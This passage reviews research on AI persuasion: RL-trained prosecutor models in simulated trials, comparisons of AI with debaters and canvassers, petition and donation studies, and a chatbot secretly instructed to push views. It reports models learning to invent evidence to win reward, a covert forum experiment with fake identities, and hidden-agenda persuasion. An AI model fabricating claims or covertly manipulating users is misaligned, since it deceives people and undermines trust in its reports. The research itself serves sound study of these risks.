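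Training also changed how they argued. With the stubborn juror, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Almost every game now included at least one, compared with 73 percent of games against a juror who started out neutral. In a case about a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor, the 4-billion-parameter model cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence. It also cited surveillance video from a pub, though the Old Bailey cases date from 1674 to 1913, before surveillance video existed.

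A human juror would probably have found the video ridiculous. But Wei and colleagues had told the simulated juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had less reason to be suspicious than a real juror would. This is a large part of why the result is weak evidence about persuading people. The researchers didn't test their prosecutors on people, and they acknowledge that simulated jurors may respond differently.

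The researchers analysed 8,800 games to find out what the reward encouraged. They compared the prosecutors' tactics with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions used. Inventing evidence, distorting it and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction. Several legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, also did well. The reward didn't distinguish legitimate tactics from illegitimate ones, so training could settle on whichever successful tactics were easiest to discover.

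In the *Science* study, by contrast, made-up information didn't persuade real people any better. The task may explain part of the difference, since invented evidence can decide a trial more easily than it can settle a policy question. But a developer who saves money by training a persuader on credulous simulated people might end up with one that lies more than if it had been trained on real people.

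Wei and colleagues also tested the courtroom-trained models, without further training, in two other roles: a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist advising a patient. In these roles, the 8-billion-parameter model invented more than twice as many claims as it had before its courtroom training. Training a model to win one kind of argument could therefore make it less truthful in other settings.

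### Whether the models could recognise their fabrications

The researchers tested whether the prosecutors could recognise their own false claims as false, which would make the claims deception rather than hallucination. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three points in training. They then showed each model the evidence and asked whether a claim was true, either as a plain question or during the trial, just before the model's next argument.

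As training went on, the prosecutors' invented claims became easier to recognise as false. But when shown the same set of claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true than earlier models did. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when answering the question on its own.

Training to persuade therefore seems to have damaged the models' ability to tell which claims the evidence supported. This makes it harder to catch a dishonest persuader by asking it whether its claims are true, because some of its answers will be wrong even if it isn't hiding anything.

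### Attempts to train a more honest persuader

The simplest remedy Wei and colleagues tried was to give the prosecutor a list of 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. The permitted tactics include time pressure and appeals to fear or guilt, so a model that obeys the list could still manipulate people. Before any reinforcement learning, the list reduced the number of forbidden tactics used per game by 6 percent in the smaller model and 14 percent in the larger one.

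Training on examples of trials without forbidden tactics helped more. When the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the smaller prosecutor used 45 percent fewer forbidden tactics. But most of the benefit disappeared during reinforcement learning, because the reward still favoured whatever swayed the juror. Some models correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them.

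Changing the reward worked much better. The researchers had another copy of the juror model check each game for the 11 forbidden tactics and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. A prosecutor that moved the juror from 10 to 96 percent using three forbidden tactics would lose 0.9, more than the 0.86 it gained. After 200 steps, forbidden tactics had fallen by 57 percent in the smaller model and 55 percent in the larger. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini examples increased the reductions to 72 and 60 percent.

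Honesty made the prosecutors less effective. Training without the list or the penalty had improved their effect on the juror by 76 and 132 percent. Training with the penalty alone improved it by 27 and 26 percent, and adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised those gains to 31 and 48 percent. The examples probably helped by showing the models legitimate arguments they wouldn't have found themselves. With both the penalty and the examples, the two small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

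The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than it reduced false or distorted claims. It also depends on the checker's accuracy. Human experts who reviewed the checker's verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95 percent of them. But courtroom games come with a complete list of the evidence, which makes fabrications unusually easy to spot. A checker of political conversations would have to find out whether each claim was true, and would probably miss more fabrications.

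Finally, the researchers trained the prosecutors to recognise fabricated claims, hoping they would then stop making them. The models became almost perfect at recognising fabrications but used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

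## How AI compares with human persuaders in experiments

A model that improves with training may still be less persuasive than a good human lawyer or salesperson. To find out, researchers have to give both the same task. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. AI systems and 295 people tried to persuade 6,923 others in 18,978 typed conversations.

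In three of the experiments, AI changed opinions about British policies more than any group of people did, including champion debaters. In the fourth, it raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers.

### Who the human persuaders were

The researchers started with 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To find more talented amateurs, they ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. The 87 tournament winners in the table come from roughly the top tenth.

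They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and eleven continental champions. The debaters voted on the ten policies everyone would argue for, so they could choose the ones they expected to argue best. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
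|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | £24 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

Each lead compares the group with AI's average effect across the three experiments on opinions, which was about 12.9 pp.

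The human persuaders had financial incentives to try hard. The best four in each skilled group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. Someone exactly as persuasive as AI would have earned a £15 bonus, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

The canvassers had far more experience than the tournament winners but did no better. They may have learned little from experience because one person's results are too noisy to show which approach works, as the earlier arithmetic about fundraisers suggests. Or their skills may depend on speaking to people, or on asking for money rather than arguing about policy.

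A group's average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a debater, which was 4.0 pp below AI's average in those experiments.

These estimates can't rule out a rare exceptional persuader, though. In the first experiment, each debater held only about 18 conversations. If final ratings vary by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, luck alone will typically move the average over 18 conversations by about 3.5 points. The researchers' statistical model therefore pulls each person's estimate, even an exceptional persuader's, strongly towards the group's average. But if great persuaders were common in these groups, individual results would have varied more than luck could explain, and the debaters' results did not.

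AI also led on each of the ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them. To see if persuaders could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI and read the instructions it had been following. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in them.

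The debaters then wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and contained 54 percent more checkable claims. But the estimated gain in persuasiveness was only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance. AI was still 4.1 percentage points more persuasive than the coached debaters.

In the same experiment, the AI tied with the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, and the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about 1.7 points in either direction.

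| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | 8.3 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | 9.7 pp |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | About 12 | 9.7 pp |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | 13.9 pp |

The debaters' claim counts follow from the increase of about 1.6 claims after coaching. The effects come from slightly different statistical models, so subtracting them doesn't reproduce every difference exactly.

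### Why making more claims persuades people

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it makes more claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone.

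We shouldn't take the 89 percent too literally, because there were only thirteen groups and they differed in many other ways. The results for the limited AI are better evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random. It made about a third as many claims, and people who talked to it rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the persuader understood them fell about half as much.

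Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones predicted a group's effect less well than counting them all (R² = 0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up, so an honest persuader would get little credit for its honesty.

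Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional claim adds less than the one before. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised AI's effect by 4.2 pp. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 pp would take about 114 claims in total. At AI's usual number of words per claim, that is nearly 5,900 words in a 14-minute conversation, or about 420 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. AI can't become much more persuasive just by writing more, so large improvements would have to come from better choices about what to write.

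The researchers offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Making many claims may persuade people because one of the claims happens to suit the listener. This explanation would support the conjecture most, because a system might learn from recorded conversations to predict which argument would suit someone, and could then leave out the rest. If people are instead impressed by the number of claims, knowing more about each listener would help much less. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

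### Whether AI argued better or just wrote more

When AI wrote about 55 words per message, it was only as persuasive as champion debaters who had spent eight hours studying it, which suggests that its wins came from how much it wrote.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, however. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, yet persuaded people no better. If claims had worked equally well for both, the limited AI should have won by about 3.6 pp, based on the pattern among the AI persuaders. The debaters must have had some other advantage, perhaps choosing their points better or responding better to what people wrote. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims across all conversations, human persuaders came out 1.4 pp ahead of AI, although this could be chance.

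Limiting the AI was also a rough test because it changed message length and speed together, so we don't know which mattered more. The models wrote shorter messages only because they were instructed to, and a model trained to write briefly might have done better. But not being able to start typing while they waited for a reply also slowed the human persuaders down.

### What the result implies for learning from video

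The AI persuaders were ordinary commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hackenburg and colleagues only gave the models instructions, and did not train them on filmed conversations or optimise them for persuasion. The experiments therefore show that AI can beat skilled people at typed argument without the training that the conjecture describes.

The models benefited from a small search by people. The models were instructed to provide information, the strategy that had worked best of the eight tested in the 2025 *Science* study. The debaters first saw those instructions during coaching.

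Without its advantage in output, a system that talked aloud would start roughly level with a well-coached debater, if the typed results are a guide, and any lead would have to come from what it learned from video. It might start lower, since the debaters could use their voices and faces too. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of the institute's research, accordingly limits its claim about beating experts to short text conversations.

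Some evidence also suggests that social skill matters less than expected. In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or listening and open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. A model could learn a lot about listening and storytelling from video, but those skills may not help much in policy arguments between strangers.

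We could test what training adds by comparing an AI system trained on persuasive conversations with one that is only prompted, while limiting both to human writing speed and message length. If the trained system clearly beat both the prompted system and the coached debaters, its lead could not come from writing more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not include a trained system.

### Raising money for charity

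For the fourth experiment, the researchers chose a task that suited the human professionals. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

People who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had a neutral conversation, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence (14.7 percentage points of the bonus) between the model and the canvassers arose partly because more people donated and partly because donors gave more.

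Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at between 11.3 and 18.1 pence.

It is less clear why the model won. People rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had affected them, covering emotion, regret, commitment and information. The biggest differences were on questions about making a specific plan to donate. But because the model scored higher on every question, people may mostly have been reporting that it convinced them. The researchers also didn't test a limited AI on this task, so it is unknown whether the model's lead came from writing more.

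### Getting people to sign petitions

Research on petitions gives another reason to doubt that a large number of facts explains the donations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

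The AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two studies and by 19.7 points in the second. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the AISI review, says the share in the second study rose from about 21 percent to about 40 percent.

The second study compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective at getting signatures, but it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. A model that could choose freely among all the strategies did best, raising it by 23.7 points.

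Persuading people to act may differ from changing their opinions partly because the two work on different people. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but won signatures mainly from people who did. Supporters don't need more arguments, so the persuader has to get them to do something they already favour.

Effects on opinions and on signing could still be related, despite the lack of a detectable correlation. The first study had 15 combinations of model and instructions, with about 430 people in each. With groups this small, chance could move each estimate of signing by about 2 percentage points, enough to hide a modest correlation.

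The petition studies had no human persuaders, so they can't show that AI is better than people at this task. The researchers compared their results with other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found the AI effects were similar or larger. But the other experiments used different petitions and reached people in different ways, and these differences may have affected the results more than who did the persuading.

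### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the persuadees from all four experiments again. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp.

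At follow-up, 14 percent of AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect. This suggests that AI's effect lasted better, but the remaining human effect could plausibly be as high as 1.9 percentage points, so AI may have no advantage in durability. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up.

Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. By then, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Campaigners who talk to voters months before an election need a lasting effect, unlike fundraisers who collect the money immediately.

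The small effect on opinions that remained after ten months is some evidence that people hadn't raised their ratings only to be polite or to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to do so again that much later. There is also no sign that AI's effect faded faster than the human one, as it should have if long, rapid messages had won quick agreement that people abandoned once they had time to think.

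### Earlier contests with ordinary people

AI had already been more persuasive than less expert people before these experiments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 percent of debates, excluding ties.

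It is unclear whether personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The study originally reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without them, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personalisation raised the odds of higher agreement by 49 percent, but the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to more than twice as large. The much larger *Science* study found little benefit from personalisation.

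In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers, so following bad advice cost them money. A human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

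Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5 percent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 percent. They got 70.2 percent of the answers right on their own, 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the last two figures were 78.0 and 62.4 percent. Claude was better than the humans at both helping and misleading people, and its advantage was larger at misleading them.

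On the first quiz question, people were about 13 points more likely to follow Claude than a human persuader. This lead fell by about a point with each question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer.

People seem to have trusted Claude less after they caught it being wrong. Those who had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for everyone else. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference. If the gap only reflected people who were more sceptical from the start, a similar gap should have appeared with human persuaders.

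This is a problem for any persuader that deals with the same person repeatedly and is often wrong in ways the person can notice. Errors are much easier to notice in a quiz than in politics. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rarely noticed false claims, so a persuader might keep their trust for longer.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at misleading people. This result is less reliable because Liu and colleagues compared the model with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment instead of testing both at the same time.

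They also found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than the human persuaders did, which might explain its success. That explanation now looks weaker, because the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question in the quiz, while human persuaders wrote 14, so it may have shared later models' advantage of producing more text.

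In a covert experiment that Linch describes, researchers from Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In a more ordinary test based on the same forum, OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's arguments, and the model ranked around the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts' higher rank partly reflects lying, because they invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and most honest users can't claim such relevant experience.

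### Why the results differ

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. AI was ahead by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, and the true average probably lies between −0.05 and 0.09.

This average combines very different comparisons. Seven of the 12 used a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections or keep adding facts. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were much weaker than the models that beat the debaters. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before any of the experiments with elite debaters or canvassers. Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation among the 12 results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular comparison.

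Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the model, the format and the topic explain most of this variation, and that AI now wins because newer studies test advanced models in live conversation. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues is weak support for it. The three factors together accounted for 82 percent of the differences between studies, and conversation appeared to help AI a great deal. But with only 12 results, a statistical model with that many factors can easily fit noise. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better against people than GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe.

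Some impressive results come from comparing AI with something easier to beat than a skilled person. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which AI debated by text with thousands of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Tadepalli, the conversations moved voters several times as much as typical political advertisements do. But an advertisement is short and can't reply, so this comparison doesn't show that AI would beat a human canvasser who talked with the same voter for just as long.

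Limits on AI's speed and message length are the clearest explanation for at least some of the disagreement, because those limits alone were enough to remove its lead over the coached debaters. Many earlier experiments also kept AI's messages short. Five of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis, for example, used texts of fewer than 200 words, less than an unrestricted AI wrote in a single reply in the experiment with the debaters.

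## Whether people can be moved much further, and whether laboratory results carry over

In typed argument, AI has changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, so the debaters had not reached the limit of persuasion. The fourth premise of the conjecture is that a better persuader would move the same people further than the best humans do. The measuring scale leaves room for this, since 52 percent of the people who had opposed a policy in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues still didn't support it after talking to AI. But nobody knows whether any message could have won them over. The fifth premise is that the gain would hold outside the training situation. There is more direct evidence on this premise, and most of it is discouraging for the conjecture.

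### Whether evolution made people hard to persuade

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to expect a low ceiling on persuasion. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost from being manipulated, so there shouldn't be many easy ways for an untrusted stranger to talk someone into an important action. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues at greater length that human communication could have lasted only if listening usually benefited the listener, so people evolved to compare what they hear with what they already know and to judge whether the speaker deserves trust.

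Barnes adds that deliberate attempts at extreme persuasion have mostly failed. The best-known attempt is MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research programme on mind control, though Barnes suspects it was not very well run.

The evolutionary argument applies best to quick attempts by strangers to change what someone does in an important matter. It gives less reason to expect resistance when a mistake has no consequences, as when people rate a policy in a survey, and little reason to expect it when people have come to trust the persuader. Defences that evolved against human persuaders only had to be good enough to stop humans, so they may fail against a machine that can produce dozens of relevant facts in a few minutes.

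People may even resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people debated a language model on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think a chatbot's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

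This may not hold for subjects people care about. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, it told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human. The difference in persuasive effect was 0.00 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.03. People with firm views on immigration may defend them whether they think they are talking to an AI or a human.

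*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The models were allowed to lie, and argued either for the theory or against it. They could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage, though it should have one if people are good at spotting bad arguments. People who talked to a model promoting the conspiracy also reported more trust in AI than those who talked to a model debunking it.

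The truth did have some advantages. Very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction could undo the effect of the model arguing for it. So people respond to evidence. But they can only check a claim against what they know, and a model can easily bring up things they have never looked into.

### What the small effects of political advertising show

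Political campaigns have spent heavily on persuasion with little effect. Velez and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. They also cite an analysis of 49 field experiments that found campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. Barnes notes that only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

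These advertising results don't imply a low limit on how much conversation can persuade people. An advertisement is over in a minute and can't answer objections, opposing campaigns advertise too, and most voters already know which party they prefer. People who barely respond to an advertisement may respond to 14 minutes of argument about a policy they have rarely thought about.

The advertisements' similar effects are a bigger problem for the conjecture. If one professional advertisement works about as well as another, a system that tested thousands of them would find few that were much better. But people who share a profession and similar habits made these advertisements, so their similar effects don't show that every possible message would work equally well.

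Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages will persuade the public. This fits the earlier point that no human has been able to test thousands of variants on similar people. Campaigns that can't recognise their best messages are probably not using them, so a system that can recognise them could do better. But practitioners would also predict badly if the messages hardly differed in persuasiveness. So without large-scale testing, humans could have missed more persuasive messages, but we can't tell how much more persuasive those would be.

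### Opinions and costly acts

Moving a slider from 50 to 60 has no consequences for the person moving it, and people are presumably more careful when they have something to lose. The donation, petition and quiz experiments show that AI can influence more than survey answers. But the stakes in all three were low, so we can infer little from them about whether AI could persuade someone to change jobs or hand over their savings.

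Even a real change of belief may not affect what people do. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Debunking a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, but promoting one raised people's belief in it with little effect on what they posted. Perhaps they were still reluctant to repeat the theory in public.

Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide people's actions from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to, and thinks the second kind is probably easier to change but matters less. A system rewarded according to survey answers might therefore improve mostly at changing beliefs that have little effect on behaviour.

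### What more time with each person could add

Barnes's main reason for thinking people could be moved much further is that human persuaders have too little time with them. A canvasser gets a few minutes with each person, while a friend or partner may have years. Barnes expects friends and partners to have much more influence, but concedes that data on this is hard to get. The available comparisons can also mislead, because people tend to choose friends and partners who already agree with them. A partner also has to live with the results of bad advice, which gives people a reason to trust a partner that doesn't apply to a chatbot.

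Some arithmetic shows how much repeated contact could matter. Suppose every conversation moves a person by e points towards the persuader's view, and a share k of the total effect survives until the next conversation. Just after each conversation, the total effect approaches

e + ke + k²e + … = e / (1 − k)

If one conversation has an effect e of 10 pp and 40 percent of it survives for a month, the total effect of monthly conversations approaches 10 / 0.6 ≈ 17 pp. With weekly conversations, about 80 percent survives from one to the next, so the total approaches about 49 pp. A persuader could therefore become much more influential by talking to people more often, without becoming more skilled.

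The calculation overestimates the effect of repeated conversations because it assumes that the fiftieth works as well as the first. A persuader will probably use its best arguments early, and a person who hears about the same subject every week may become annoyed or suspicious.

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is a weak test of whether repetition increases persuasion. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to argue about universal basic income. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard its arguments in 1.87 conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect was growing. However, even the group with the most predicted openings averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks,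 so the experiment provides little evidence about a companion that argues its case every day.

### Persuading people with offers that benefit them

An AI system might also surpass humans at persuasion without overcoming anyone's defences. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interests. An AI system that was better than any human at finding actions that benefit both sides could persuade people with true evidence. Binder considers this a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects that bound to be substantially superhuman for sufficiently intelligent models.

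For example, a charity's chatbot might point out that a donor who gave shares instead of cash would save tax, and so could give more at the same cost. A human fundraiser could do the same, but few know enough about both tax law and each donor. People have no evolved reason to resist such an offer if they can tell it is honest.

Binder's argument works best when the persuader can choose what to propose. A campaign for one candidate has only that candidate to offer, and for many voters there may be no true argument that voting for the candidate serves their interests. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect that persuasion could become much more effective in sales and negotiation, where the parties can look for a better deal, but not in elections.

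### How few people will talk to a persuader

Researchers pay people to listen in experiments, but outside experiments a persuader first has to get people's attention. For this reason, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part.

Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get that attention by placing advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (less than 1 percent) wrote at least two. If 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, saw the advertisement and responded at that second rate, they would have about 1.1 million conversations. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, these would produce about 57,000 votes, spread across the country. The researchers think even this may be too high,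 because the advertisements came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign.

Campaigns had similar trouble in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli reports that one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, and that only 1.7 percent replied. Between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, so the chatbots had long exchanges with two or three of every thousand people they contacted.

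The reluctance may have more to do with persuasion than with AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain were slightly less willing to take part in outreach that aimed to persuade them, while the use of AI made no clear difference. If persuasion is what puts people off, human campaigners face the same problem, and AI could keep its advantage over them among the few people who do talk.

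A persuader could instead wait for people to bring up politics with a chatbot they already use, but people rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. In about one conversation in ten thousand, the user asked for a voting recommendation.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

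The earlier cost estimates, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional campaigning, depend heavily on one assumption about how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive if people saw it as a YouTube advertisement. Chen and colleagues found that a persuasive video and a chatbot had similar effects in a survey, with about 5 percentage points remaining after a month. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the video's effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, and answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent.

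The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points. At 5 cents per viewer ($50 per thousand), that is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its survey effect.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
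| Video 14%, chatbot 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |

The first row gives the published estimates, and the other two apply the experts' median answer to the same figures. With that answer, video is far cheaper even if the chatbot is as persuasive outside the survey as in it. The chatbot's effect probably shrinks less than a video's, since a conversation is harder to ignore than an advertisement. It would still shrink somewhat, because Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey-takers did.

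Better models could change the comparison, since the chatbots in these experiments ran on versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025. Doubling a chatbot's lasting effect would halve its cost per voter, but to match a video at $7, the effect would have to grow about seven to ten times, to between 35 and 50 percentage points. Cheaper computing would make almost no difference, because running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Most of the money went on finding people and getting them to talk.

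### Looking for AI persuasion in the world

Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, we should see it working. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have also done badly. None of the five in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

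Tadepalli concludes that the persuasion seen in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world. The evidence is convincing about reach, but less so about what happens once a conversation starts. Most of the midterm spending went on advertisements, which can't hold a conversation whether AI or a person makes them. The election result is also a poor test for small effects. If AI had moved the vote by one point, other causes could easily have hidden it, and the last polls would already have reflected any effect that came before them. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report used models much weaker than those that later beat the debaters.

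Linch also gives real-world evidence more weight than the experiments, and so ranks AI below the median professional outside the laboratory. For example, Linch says people in industries that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other office workers do, and much less than software engineers do. If AI were as good as a professional at many of these industries' tasks, firms should have adopted it faster.

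This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people adopt a tool faster when they can see that it works. A programmer can find out within minutes by running the code, while a sales manager may need thousands of conversations to detect a modest improvement and may not bother to measure it. Linch's estimate also covers long relationships and political movements, which the laboratory experiments didn't test, so AI could be better than professionals at short typed arguments and worse at most other kinds of persuasion.

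### An assistant with a hidden agenda

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is better evidence, because it measured laboratory-style and everyday persuasion in the same group of people. The participants, American registered voters, used the assistant for four weeks before it began arguing, so they had time to get used to it. The researchers chose basic income as the topic partly because it would come up naturally in conversations about work and money.

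The researchers expected nearly everyone to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of its conversations.

The effect was small only partly because the argument never reached some people. Adjusting for them raised the estimated effect from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark may be a weak form of persuasion. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one.

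A hidden instruction worked better when people were discussing the subject. Earlier in the experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk with the assistant about social media, and secretly told it to present a positive view to some of them. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

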